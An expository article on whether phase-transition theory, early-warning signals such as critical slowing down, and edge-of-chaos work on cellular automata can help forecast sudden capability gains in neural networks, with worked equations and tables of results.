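# Predicting sudden capability gains in AI: phase transitions, cellular automata and early-warning signals

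## Phase transitions, sudden change and warning signals

A sudden capability gain is an abrupt improvement in what an artificial neural network can do, either during training or from one model size to the next. Neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots, mostly improve gradually, and their average error falls along a smooth curve with more training or more parameters. But individual abilities sometimes improve abruptly. A network may fail at a task for most of its training and then master it within a short stretch, or a large model may handle a task on which smaller models of the same design do no better than guessing.

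People who decide whether to train a model further or release it would like advance warning of sudden capability gains. Some research on predicting them borrows from physics, where abrupt changes such as boiling are called phase transitions and measurable signs precede some of them. Researchers have also compared phase transitions to changes in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by one local rule in discrete steps. The behaviour of these grids can pass from order to chaos as the rule changes. How much of the physics applies to neural networks depends on the details of both, starting with what happens during a training run.

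### How a network trains, and the two axes

A neural network is a large calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model, for example, takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is a single number that measures how bad those predictions are. It is high when the model assigns a low probability to the true next token. Training repeats a small operation, called a step, many times. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower it, and moves every weight a little in that direction.

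Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so researchers can later measure how an ability grew. The weights start at random values and the training examples arrive in shuffled order. A single random number, the seed, fixes both. Ten runs with different seeds produce networks that differ only by chance, which is about as close as the field comes to laboratory replicates.

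Most language models are transformers, a design built around attention. At each position in the text, an attention head scores the earlier positions for relevance and takes a weighted mix of the information stored there. A transformer has many heads in each of many layers, and training determines what each head responds to. A network's loss on the training examples can fall almost to zero while the network still fails on new ones. Success on new examples, called generalisation, can come much later than the fit to the training examples.

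An ability can jump during a single training run or across separate models of increasing size or compute (the total amount of arithmetic used in training). In the first case, researchers test successive checkpoints of the same network and find that the score rises sharply between two of them. In the second, they compare fully trained models. An emergent ability is near chance level in the smaller models and well above it in the larger ones.

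Jumps over training time and jumps with model size are easy to confuse. If a small model needs 60,000 steps to acquire an ability and a large one needs 30,000, stopping both runs at step 40,000 leaves only the large model with the ability. A jump that happened during training then looks like an effect of size. The two kinds of jump also provide different data for early warning. A single run leaves a continuous record, so researchers can watch for fluctuations in the loss or the weights before the jump, whereas a family of models provides only a handful of separate points, and no single model passes through the threshold.

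*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes its object of study as a coupled system that depends on architecture, starting weights, optimisation, data and scale. An experimenter can vary any of these, so anyone who claims a "transition" has to name the quantity that crossed the threshold.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

A phase transition is a qualitative change in a system's collective behaviour when some quantity crosses a threshold. The control parameter is the quantity the experimenter varies, and the order parameter is a measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. *Dynamical criticality* (Roli, Villani and colleagues, 2015) gives boiling water as a standard example. When water boils at constant pressure, the control parameter is temperature, and the order parameter can be the density of the substance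 minus the density of the gas. This difference drops abruptly to zero at 100 °C, and boiling absorbs a definite amount of energy, the latent heat. This is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps because one stable state replaces another.

Iron, by contrast, is magnetic below 1,043 kelvin even without an outside field, and its magnetisation shrinks to zero without a jump as the iron warms to that temperature. Only the rate of shrinking changes abruptly. This is a second-order, or continuous, transition.

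Near a continuous transition, the important quantities follow power laws. Just below the threshold temperature T_c, the magnetisation is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where β is a positive number called a critical exponent. The distance over which one part of the material influences another also follows a power law, growing without limit as T approaches T_c. The exponents do not depend on the details of the material, and wide classes of otherwise different systems share the same values, a property physicists call universality. Universality gives some reason to hope for laws that also hold for neural networks, but someone would have to measure the exponents to find out.

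This description of phase transitions is exact only in the limit of a very large system. Suppose that N units all settle in the same state, either A or B, and that a control parameter h sets each unit's advantage in A, in units of the thermal noise. The chance of finding the group in A is then 1/(1 + e^(−Nh)). This chance climbs from 10% to 90% as h crosses a range of 0.44 for N = 10, or 0.0044 for N = 1,000. The curve is a smooth S at any finite N and becomes a step only as N goes to infinity.

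A steep curve at one system size is weak evidence of a phase transition, because many processes without one also produce an S-shaped curve. Scoring can also turn a smooth gain into a jump if the test gives no credit for nearly right answers. A strict claim needs evidence that the change sharpens in a predictable way as the system grows, which physicists check by finite-size scaling. For a continuous transition, the claim also needs measured critical exponents and fluctuations of the order parameter that grow with system size at the threshold. For a first-order transition, repeated measurements at the threshold should find the system sometimes in one state and sometimes in the other, but rarely in between. Testing for either in a neural network takes many training runs, since it means training at several widths or on several amounts of data, with many seeds at each.

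### Why recovery slows near a threshold

The warning signs come from a neighbouring part of the theory, and one equation is enough to obtain them. Let x be the state of a system and r its control parameter, with

dx/dt = r − x²

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) starts from the equation dx/dt = r − x² because many systems near a fold reduce to it. A fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, is a threshold at which a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish. When r is positive, the equation has equilibria at √r and −√r. The one at √r is stable, since dx/dt is negative just above it and positive just below, and the one at −√r is unstable. As r falls, the two move closer together until they merge at r = 0. Below zero there is no equilibrium, and x decreases without bound.

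If a small disturbance y moves the system away from its stable state, then x = √r + y. Substituting gives dy/dt = −2√r·y − y², and for small y the last term is negligible. This leaves dy/dt = −ky with k = 2√r, so the disturbance decays as e^(−kt). The recovery rate k goes to zero as r does, which is called critical slowing down.

Real systems are constantly subject to small disturbances, which can be modelled as random noise of strength s. In a short time dt, the noise adds s²dt to the variance V of y, while the pull back to the stable state removes 2kV dt. The two balance at V = s²/(2k). The correlation between values of y one time unit apart is e^(−k), the fraction of a deviation that remains after that time.

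| r | Recovery rate k | Correlation one time unit apart | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 s² |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² |

Between r = 1 and r = 0.01, the variance grows tenfold and successive readings go from nearly unrelated to very similar. The method is attractive because an observer can see both changes in the record of x without knowing r or the equation. But at r = 0.25, three-quarters of the way to the threshold, the variance has only doubled, so most of the signal comes late. At r = 0.01, only 0.2 separates the stable state from the unstable one, so moderate noise can push the system past the unstable state before r reaches zero. For this reason, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues concede in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the 2009 review that set out this programme, that the moment of a transition stays hard to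 predict even when the trend is visible.

The derivation also assumes that r changes slowly while x settles quickly. In a training run the weights never settle, and the parameter that changes is usually training time itself. The argument can still apply if a slow variable governs a fast one. For example, the slow variable could be an internal structure that grows gradually, and the fast one could be the step-to-step fluctuations in the loss. Anyone looking for critical slowing down in a network has to specify which quantities correspond to r and x.

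### When a warning should appear

Only some kinds of abrupt change should produce warning signals. In a continuous transition, the force that restores the old state weakens to zero at the threshold, so the system recovers more slowly from disturbances and its fluctuations grow. The same happens when a state loses stability at a fold, even though the system then jumps to a different state.

A system can also switch between two states that both remain stable, and this switch may come without slowing down. For example, the system dx/dt = h + x − x³ has two equally favoured stable states at h = 0, at x = −1 and x = 1, and the recovery rate in each is 2, as in the first row of the table. In a large system, patches of the newly favoured state can form and spread once h passes zero. The switch then comes while the old state still recovers quickly from small disturbances, so the variance gives no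 warning. If the system stays in the old state, as superheated water does, the switch comes only when h reaches about 0.385, where the old state disappears in a fold, and slowing down does precede the jump. A first-order transition can therefore come with or without a warning, depending on where the system leaves its old state. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) sorts abrupt shifts by mechanism and places the switch at the point where both states are equally favoured (the Maxwell point) among those without slowing down.

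In a model of a three-species food chain spread over six patches, a small rise in environmental randomness drives the top predator extinct, and neither the variance nor the skew of any population changes beforehand. In another model, of a chaotically fluctuating prey population, the variance falls as the collapse approaches, so a monitor that uses rising variance as its warning signal would wrongly indicate that the risk was falling.

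The last kind is a jump by pure chance. The system itself doesn't change, but a run of random disturbances pushes it into another stable state. The theory gives no reason to expect a warning in this case. The 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* similarly concludes that slowing-down signals suit one kind of tipping, the gradual loss of stability, and that ecological shifts have at least three other kinds.

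Recovery can also slow when no catastrophic shift is coming. In *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, van Nes and Scheffer (2007) point out that recovery slows wherever an equilibrium changes its stability, including at thresholds where the system only starts to oscillate. They add that it can also slow when the system is only becoming more sensitive. Kefi and co-authors (2013) object to the widespread view that slowing down is specific to tipping points. They argue that it indicates growing sensitivity to disturbance, and that a catastrophic shift is only one possible result.

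### The record outside AI

Scheffer and colleagues cited some encouraging results. Experiments with lasers and with neurons confirmed slowing down at a bifurcation. A study of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past found a significant rise in autocorrelation before each one. In recordings of brain activity, variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure.

Controlled experiments soon followed. Boettiger and colleagues consider the best demonstrations to be experiments on yeast and cyanobacteria cultures, in which recovery slowed as the population neared a known threshold. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how Carpenter and colleagues tipped a whole lake by adding top predators over three years, while monitoring a neighbouring lake as a reference. The signals appeared in the manipulated lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. In all of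 these experiments, the researchers knew that a threshold existed and pushed the system towards it. The method works when the system has the right mechanism and the data are good.

Much of this literature left out how often early-warning signals give false alarms, and Boettiger and Hastings set out to measure this. They used three time series: a simulated population on its way to collapse, water fleas that an earlier experiment had driven towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each series, one of a steady system and one of a system approaching a fold, and simulated 500 new series from each fitted model. They then tested how well two methods could tell the two sets of simulations apart. The usual method tests for a rising trend in variance, while theirs compares how probable the data are under the two models.

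| Series | Collapses caught at a 5% false-alarm rate: variance trend | Same: model comparison | False-alarm rate when catching 90% of collapses: variance trend | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 points | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas, 16 points | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core, 121 points | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm sounded at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses at a 5% false-alarm rate. The ice-core figure is the awkward one because that series comes from the same analysis that supplied the eight climate cases. The perfect score in the model comparison is somewhat less impressive than it looks, since the simulated series follow the same equations that the method fits. But the variance trend had the same advantage, because half the series did contain a fold, and it still did badly on two of the three.

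A second problem is how researchers choose their cases. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population with two stable states, one of them extinction, and held every parameter constant so that the population was not approaching a threshold. Some runs still collapsed by chance, and Boettiger and Hastings selected 266 of these and measured the stretch before each collapse. Rising variance and autocorrelation were clearly more common there than in the runs as a whole. Because the system is pulled strongly back to its stable state, it can escape only through a quick series of steps in one direction, which produces high autocorrelation and variance in a sliding window. Anyone who collected only historical collapses would have wrongly concluded that the warning signals worked.

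Another ecologist, Drake, then proposed using this bias to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that large excursions showed the same rising pattern even in a system with a single stable state, which cannot collapse. By their arithmetic, the waiting time for an excursion of size L under noise of strength σ grows like e^(L²/σ²), while its duration grows only like log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 3σ makes the wait about 150 times longer and the excursion 1.6 times longer, so any signal lasts about as long as the excursion itself.

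*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) describes whole classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never have a critical transition. A study of neural networks that examines only training runs in which an ability appeared selects its cases by outcome, as a study of only historical collapses does. It also needs runs in which the ability did not appear, for comparison.

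Most of these examples track one or two quantities, but a neural network has millions of weights or more and may be more like a lattice, where many simple units interact with their neighbours. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) simulated three such systems: a cellular automaton of dryland vegetation, a noisy equation for the spread of biomass, and the Ising model, the standard toy model of a magnet. Each can undergo an abrupt or a continuous transition, depending on its settings. They computed 14 candidate warning statistics from the simulations, half of which contained no transition, and trained neural classifiers on these statistics to predict whether a transition was coming and which type it would be.

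The classifiers did well on fresh simulations of the system they were trained on. On other systems, results ranged from almost as good down to F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) near 0.5, the team's baseline for random guessing. A classifier trained on the automaton worked much better on the biomass equation than one trained on the biomass equation did on the automaton. Dylewsky and colleagues suspect that the systems share some warning signs but show them at different strengths. Statistics that describe spatial pattern, such as the distribution of patch sizes, transferred best, while plain spatial autocorrelation did poorly. The conventional statistics were better at distinguishing abrupt transitions from continuous ones, but only on systems included in the training.

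Their explanation is that slowing down is generic near simple bifurcations, whereas transitions in systems with many interacting parts show more varied signs, and no theorem covers them all. Three toy systems cannot settle this, but they give some reason to doubt that a signal found in one kind of network will work unchanged in another.

### What turns a warning into a forecast

A quantity that changes before a jump is a candidate warning signal, but it counts as a forecast only if it changes early enough to be useful. Researchers who claim success should therefore report the lead time, which is the number of training steps or the range of model sizes between the warning and the event. In the lattice study, the transferred classifiers did no better than chance at lead times beyond about 200 time steps. The study also dated each transition by the steepest point of the change, so accuracy near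 zero lead time reflects detection of a shift already well under way rather than a forecast.

Big jumps are presumably uncommon, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a signal catches most jumps. Suppose that one training run in ten gains some ability abruptly. At its best in the table above, the variance trend catches 90% of events with a 49% false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would flag 90 of the 100 jumps in 1,000 runs and 441 of the 900 runs without one, so about five in six alarms would be false. To measure the false-alarm rate, a researcher needs runs in which the ability never appears.

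A forecast should also give a calibrated probability of the event. Among runs to which a method gives a 70% chance of a jump, about 70% should jump. Dylewsky and colleagues rescaled their classifiers' outputs to calibrate them. Without calibration, nobody can judge whether an alarm justifies pausing a run.

Finally, the test has to use unseen cases, with the method fixed before the outcomes are known. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that simulations and laboratory studies make their assessments after the fact, whereas managers of a wild bird population don't know its fate. To keep test cases unseen, the lattice team put all eight samples from each simulation on the same side of the split between training and test data. Checkpoints from one training run should also be kept together, since neighbouring checkpoints are nearly copies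 of each other. A harder test would hold back a whole task or architecture.

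## Cellular automata between order and chaos

The simplest cellular automata are single rows of cells, each in state 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new state that depends only on its own current state and those of its two immediate neighbours. A rule lists the new state for every possible pattern of three cells. There are 2³ = 8 patterns and so 2⁸ = 256 rules, known as the elementary cellular automata. Some stop changing, others produce apparently random patterns, and at least one can carry out any computation. This variety led several researchers to suspect that the ability to compute appears near a phase transition between order and chaos.

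### Rule numbers and Wolfram's four classes

The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave each rule a number from 0 to 255. The number's eight binary digits are the new states of the middle cell for the patterns 111, 110, and so on down to 000.

| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
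| Rule 204 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The row for rule 30 is 00011110, which is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30. Starting from a single 1, rule 30 gives:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

In the row for step 1, for example, the fourth cell is a 1 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so its pattern is 011 and it stays 1. The fifth cell has the pattern 111 and becomes 0. The number of 1s in each row goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, and on a wider row the pattern stays so irregular that the software package Mathematica has used rule 30 to generate random numbers. Under rule 204, by contrast, the output is 1 exactly when the middle cell is already 1, so every row is a copy of the one before.

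Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by what they do from a random start. Class 1 automata settle into one uniform state. Class 2 automata, such as rule 204, settle into a fixed or repeating pattern. Class 3 automata, such as rule 30, continue to look random indefinitely. In class 4, localised structures form, travel and collide in complicated ways. Rule 110 is the standard example, and with a suitable starting pattern it can carry out any computation that a programmable computer can.

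Wolfram's classes describe what an observer sees, and class 4 is vague because he never stated precise conditions for it, as *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) points out. The paper also notes that a finite row of L cells has only 2^L possible configurations, so every automaton on it must eventually repeat itself. "Chaotic" here means that the repetition takes far too long for anyone to see.

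### Langton's experiment

Wolfram's classes do not say where in the space of rules each kind of behaviour lies. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for a quantity that would arrange the rules from order to chaos. Let each cell have K possible states and let its new state depend on N cells, so that the rule table has K^N entries. Choose one state as the quiet state, and let n be the number of entries that lead to it. Langton's parameter is then

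λ = (K^N − n) / K^N

The parameter λ is the fraction of entries in a cellular automaton's rule table that do not lead to the quiet state. At λ = 0, every pattern leads to the quiet state, and at λ = 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of states, all states are equally common in the table. For a two-state rule with 0 as the quiet state, λ is the share of 1s in the table.

Langton's main illustration used rows of 128 cells joined into a ring, with K = 4 and N = 5, so the table had 1,024 entries. He began with a table in which almost every entry led to the quiet state, then replaced a few randomly chosen quiet entries at a time with other states. At each value of λ, he ran the automaton from a random start and recorded the transient, the stretch before the automaton settles into its long-run behaviour.

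| λ | Long-run behaviour | Approximate transient, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Uniform | 2 |
| 0.20 | Uniform or periodic | 7 to 10 |
| 0.40 | Periodic | 60 |
| 0.45 | Periodic, with travelling structures | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | Periodic in the end | 12,000 |
| 0.65 | Chaotic | 10 |
| 0.70 | Chaotic | 2 |
| 0.75 | Random almost at once | 1 |

Langton equated the long transients with critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly as it nears some thresholds. Far from the transition, the number of cells in the ring did not affect the length of the transient, but at λ = 0.50 the length grew roughly exponentially with the number of cells.

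For his statistics, Langton turned to two-dimensional grids, mostly of 64 × 64 cells, with eight states per cell, and ran about 10,000 randomly built rules. For each one he measured the entropy H of a cell, which is zero if the cell never changes and largest if all states are equally common. He also measured the mutual information between two cells A and B,

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

where H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. Mutual information measures how much the state of one cell reveals about the other. It can also compare a cell with itself one step later. Suppose a cell is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so that H is one bit. If its next state is always the same as its present one, the pair also has an entropy of one bit, and I = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If its next state is independent of the present one, the pair has two bits, and I = 0. A cell stuck at 0 has no entropy at all, so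 I is again 0. Mutual information is therefore low both in a dead grid and in a random one.

In Langton's grids, the average mutual information was essentially zero at low λ, jumped at the transition and then declined as λ rose further. When he plotted it against entropy, it peaked sharply at about a third of the maximum entropy.

Langton tied this region to computation because a computer has to store information, transmit it and let stored and transmitted information interact. In the ordered regime, a change in one cell soon dies out, so information can't travel, while in the chaotic regime a change spreads everywhere and is lost in noise. Near the transition, he found static patterns that could serve as memory and moving patterns that could serve as signals, and the two changed each other when they collided. The Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton capable of universal computation,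 has λ = 0.273, which is inside the transition region for automata of its kind. Langton therefore conjectured that computation can arise spontaneously in physical systems at or near a phase transition, especially a continuous one. This became known as the edge-of-chaos hypothesis.

The evidence for a phase transition in the strict sense was mixed. Rule tables built up along different random paths became chaotic at different values of λ. The entropy often jumped, which Langton interpreted as a sign of a first-order transition, although his hypothesis emphasizes continuous ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that the statistics showed no sharp transition when averaged over many rules. But they cite later evidence from Wootters and Langton that the transition region narrows as the number of states per cell grows, with a sharp change near λ = 0.27 in one class of infinite-state automata. That sharpening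 comes from enlarging the rule table, however, whereas in physics a transition sharpens as the system itself gets larger.

The transients are more promising as a warning signal. Along the path in the table, they grew from 2 steps to about 60 by λ = 0.40, while the behaviour was still plainly ordered. But Langton's paper does not test whether a lengthening transient predicts where a new rule table will turn chaotic, and it reports that the dynamics often passed directly from fairly ordered to fairly disordered.

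### Why lambda says little about a single rule

λ alone does not determine how an elementary automaton behaves. Rule 30 is chaotic and rule 204 copies its input unchanged, but both have four 1s among their eight entries, so both have λ = 0.5. Of the 256 elementary rules, 70 share this value. The elementary rules also do not follow Langton's order, in which behavior goes from uniform through periodic and complex to chaotic as λ increases. Rule 110, which is complex and capable of universal computation, has five 1s and λ = 0.625. This lies between the values for two of Wolfram's examples of class 3, the chaotic class: rule 22, with λ = 0.375, and rule 126, with λ = 0.75.

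The parameter fails here because it depends only on how many 1s are in the table, not on which patterns they belong to. Rule 204 outputs 1 exactly when the middle cell is already 1, so it copies every cell unchanged. λ also depends on which state is chosen as the quiet one. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns rule 110 into rule 137, which behaves the same way with the colours reversed, but λ, still counted as the share of 1s, becomes 0.375.

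Mutual information has a similar weakness. From a random start, rule 204 gives one bit of mutual information between a cell and itself a step later, the highest value possible with two states, yet the rule only stores information and computes nothing with it. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1993) write that perhaps the most serious problem in the argument is that Langton's statistics need not go together with the mechanisms that make useful computation possible.

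Langton's claim concerned the average behaviour of rules drawn at random at a given λ, and it did not cover elementary automata. He wrote that λ is only roughly correlated with behaviour when K = 2 and N = 3, so he used tables with at least 1,024 entries. Even in those large rule spaces, individual rules varied widely around the average at intermediate λ, where the interesting behaviour is supposed to occur. Knowing only a rule's λ is therefore enough to predict its behaviour with confidence near the two ends of the range, but is almost no help in the middle.

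### Packard's experiment and the 1993 repetition

Langton had shown where complicated-looking behaviour occurs, but he had no independent measure of whether those automata could compute anything useful. Norman Packard had tried to supply one in 1988 by asking whether rules selected for success at a computing task would end up near the transition.

Packard used two-state automata in which a cell's new state depends on seven cells, itself and three on each side. The rule table has 128 entries, so there are 2^128 possible rules. To estimate where the transition lies, he first measured how fast a small difference between two starting rows spreads. The average spreading rate was zero at low and high λ, highest in the middle, and changed gradually around λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.80. He took these two regions as the edges of chaos.

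The task was to decide whether a row starts with more 1s or more 0s. If there are more 1s, every cell should end up as 1, and otherwise as 0. This would be trivial for a program that could count the whole row, but each cell's next state depends on only seven cells, so the automaton has to carry information over long distances. Packard knew of a rule that does the task fairly well, named GKL after its inventors Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin. Under GKL, a cell in state 0 takes the majority value among itself and the cells one and three places to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the cells one and three places to its right.

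Packard searched for other rules with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It starts from a population of random rule tables spread evenly over λ and scores each one by the average fraction of cells that end in the correct state. It then replaces the lowest-scoring tables with new ones made by joining parts of two surviving tables and flipping a few entries at random. After 100 generations, Packard's rules had clustered around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83, close to the two edges of chaos. He concluded that evolution favours rules near the transition when a task requires complex computation.

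Mitchell and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 runs of 100 rules each. They tested every rule on 300 random starting rows of 149 cells, let it run for about 320 steps, and kept the best 50 rules in each generation. Their final rules clustered in a different region from those in the original experiment.

| | Packard | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of the two clusters | λ = 0.23 and 0.83 | λ = 0.43 and 0.57 |
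| Final rules in the two transition regions | About 66% | 5 of 3,000 |
| Range of λ with any rules left | The whole range | The middle six of 15 intervals |
| Best score | Not reported | 0.95 |

The two groups used somewhat different algorithms, and Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings. They tried one feature of his algorithm, a penalty on rules too similar to existing ones, and it made little difference. His program also regularly added random new rules and used a much higher mutation rate than theirs. They suspected that this extra randomness kept his population from settling near λ = 0.5, but they never established why his rules clustered where they did.

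Their main reason for rejecting Packard's interpretation, which does not depend on the settings, is that the task treats 0 and 1 alike, so a good rule should have nearly as many 1s as 0s in its table. A rule with λ below one half maps more patterns to 0 than to 1, so it will reduce the number of 1s on some starting rows where 1s are the majority. The share of 1s can then fall below one half, after which a rule that otherwise works correctly will turn everything to 0, the wrong answer. The same argument applies in reverse when λ is above one half. The further λ is from one half, the more rows the rule gets wrong. GKL, which scored 0.98 and beat every evolved rule, has λ of exactly one half. That value is in the middle of the chaotic region on Packard's own curve, but GKL is not chaotic.

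The population also tends to drift towards λ = 0.5 because more than ten million times as many 128-entry tables have that value as have λ = 0.25. When Mitchell and colleagues switched selection off and let the tables mix and mutate at random, the population had largely drifted to λ = 0.5 within ten generations. With selection on, however, their populations had two peaks, and drift alone would have produced only one. The two peaks came from two versions of a shortcut. One version expanded any large block of 1s until it filled the row and otherwise turned everything to 0, while the other did the reverse. A rule that expands blocks of 1s must avoid creating such blocks by accident, which is easier if most of its entries are 0.

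The 1993 runs also showed something like sudden capability gains. The best score began near 0.5 and jumped to between 0.6 and 0.7 within the first ten generations, when a rule appeared that mapped mostly-0 patterns to 0 and mostly-1 patterns to 1. It jumped again, to between 0.75 and 0.85, when the block-expanding shortcut appeared, typically by generation 20. This new strategy did not visibly split the population's λ values into two groups until about generation 35, well after the gain in performance, so λ would have been useless as a warning.

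### What survives of the hypothesis

Mitchell and colleagues claimed only a limited refutation. The majority task is a counterexample if the hypothesis means that any rule performing a complex computation must have λ near the transition. But the experiment does not settle whether computational ability is more common there on average, because every task of this kind has its own preferred λ. The test is also hard to apply to Langton's work, because Packard's 128-entry tables were smaller than any Langton had relied on.

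They also cite a result that favours a link between computation and transitions. Crutchfield and Young studied the logistic map, a one-line equation whose output becomes chaotic as its parameter rises. At the onset of chaos, they found an abrupt change in the kind of machine needed to describe the output. Work by Hanson and Crutchfield weighs against such a link. They developed filters that remove the regular background from an apparently random automaton and sometimes reveal travelling particles underneath, so an automaton that looks chaotic to the eye, and by Langton's statistics, may be processing information. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, later used such particles to explain the strategies of evolved automata. This approach examines the mechanism inside a single automaton, whereas λ is calculated only from the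 automaton's rule table.

The best support for a control parameter of Langton's kind comes from random Boolean networks, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced as a model of gene regulation. Each node is on or off and receives input from K other nodes chosen at random. Each node has its own random table that gives its next state for every combination of inputs, and each entry is "on" with probability p. If one input flips, the node's next state comes from a different entry, and two random entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Each node feeds K others on average, so one flipped node leads to about 2p(1 − p)K flipped nodes a step later. Disturbances die out if this number is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. With p = 0.5, the threshold is K = 2.

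Here p is the expected share of 1s in the tables, so it is close to λ, and it does have a definite threshold. Every node has its own table and random connections, so chance arrangements average out in a large network. In a cellular automaton, by contrast, every cell has the same table, so a peculiarity such as that of rule 204 is repeated everywhere. Roli and colleagues review studies which found that several measures of information processing in these random networks, including mutual information between nodes at successive steps, peak at the threshold. Lizier and co-workers found, though, that the transfer of information peaks slightly inside the chaotic regime. Together, these results support a weaker but better-defined version of the hypothesis, which concerns large random ensembles.

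### The Domany-Kinzel automaton, where the threshold is well established

Physicists understand one family of automata, whose rules involve chance, much better. In the Domany-Kinzel model, each cell is active or empty, and its next state depends on two neighbouring cells. If both are empty, the cell becomes empty. If exactly one is active, the cell becomes active with probability p₁, and if both are active, with probability p₂. The two probabilities are the control parameters, and the order parameter is the long-run density of active cells. According to *Crossover scaling in the Domany-Kinzel cellular automaton*, setting p₂ = 0 links the model to Wolfram's rule 18.

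An entirely empty row can never become active again, so physicists call it an absorbing state. At low p₁ all activity dies out, but above a threshold, activity in a very large row persists indefinitely. Similarly, an epidemic dies out or persists depending on the balance between infection and recovery. Hinrichsen's review *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* calls such spreading processes directed percolation and describes their transition as continuous, with critical exponents shared by many models. *Renormalization group of the Domany-Kinzel cellular automaton* places the Domany-Kinzel transition in the same class.

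A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Let ρ be the density of active cells, and suppose that neighbouring cells are independent. Exactly one of two neighbours is active with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), and both are with probability ρ², so one step later the density is

ρ′ = 2p₁ρ(1 − ρ) + p₂ρ²

When ρ is small, activity grows only if 2p₁ is greater than 1. The threshold is therefore p₁ = 1/2, and above it the steady density rises in proportion to p₁ − 1/2. This calculation uses the mean-field approximation, which Lübeck's review *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* also applies to the model. The approximation correctly predicts a continuous transition, but its numbers are wrong because active cells cluster. If each active neighbour independently passes on its activity with probability p, so that p₁ = p and p₂ = p(2 − p), the true threshold is close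 to p = 0.645.

Just above the true threshold p_c, the density is proportional to (p − p_c)^β with β ≈ 0.276, and the relaxation time is proportional to (p − p_c)^(−1.734). Nobody has derived these exponents exactly, but large simulations and series expansions agree on them to several decimal places. The next table gives both quantities relative to their values at p − p_c = 0.01.

| Distance above threshold | Density | Relaxation time |
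|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.28 | 2,900 |

The relaxation time is a much more sensitive indicator than the density. It also increases far more steeply than it would near a fold, where getting ten times closer to the fold makes recovery only about three times slower. However, measuring it takes longer and longer as the system approaches the transition.

The warning signs also depend on the direction from which p approaches the threshold. When p falls towards it, the fluctuations in an active row slow down. When p rises from below, the row is empty and nothing fluctuates, so recording it gives no warning however close the threshold is. An observer can still detect the approach by activating a few cells and measuring how long the activity survives. The approach from below may be more relevant to an ability that is absent before it appears, since a score stuck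 at zero doesn't fluctuate either.

The transition has one exceptional point, at p₂ = 1, where a cell with two active neighbours always becomes active. A block of active cells therefore never develops holes, and only its edges move. They drift outwards if p₁ is above 1/2 and inwards if it is below, so the long-run density jumps from 0 to 1 as p₁ passes 1/2. *Local Reversibility and Divergent Markov Length in 1+1-D Directed Percolation* (2025) assigns this end of the transition line to a separate class, compact directed percolation. The relaxation time still grows without limit there, so a strong warning can precede a jump in the order parameter.

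The Domany-Kinzel model also suggests that Langton's longest transients, which lasted 12,000 steps at λ = 0.50, occurred past the transition, if the comparison holds for his deterministic rules. In the model, all activity on a finite row eventually dies out by chance. At the threshold, the time this takes grows as a power of the number of cells, roughly tripling when the row doubles in length. Above the threshold, it grows exponentially. Langton found expansion and collapse in balance at λ = 0.45. At λ = 0.50, activity tended to expand until a large fluctuation ended it, and the length of transients grew exponentially with the number of cells.

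### From rules to networks

In all these measurements, the researcher fixes a rule, runs the automaton, records what it does and then moves on to another rule. The control parameter is a property of the rule, and the running time only allows the automaton to settle. In AI, researchers vary the amount of data, the size of the model or the length of training, and none of these corresponds to λ or p₁ in an obvious way.

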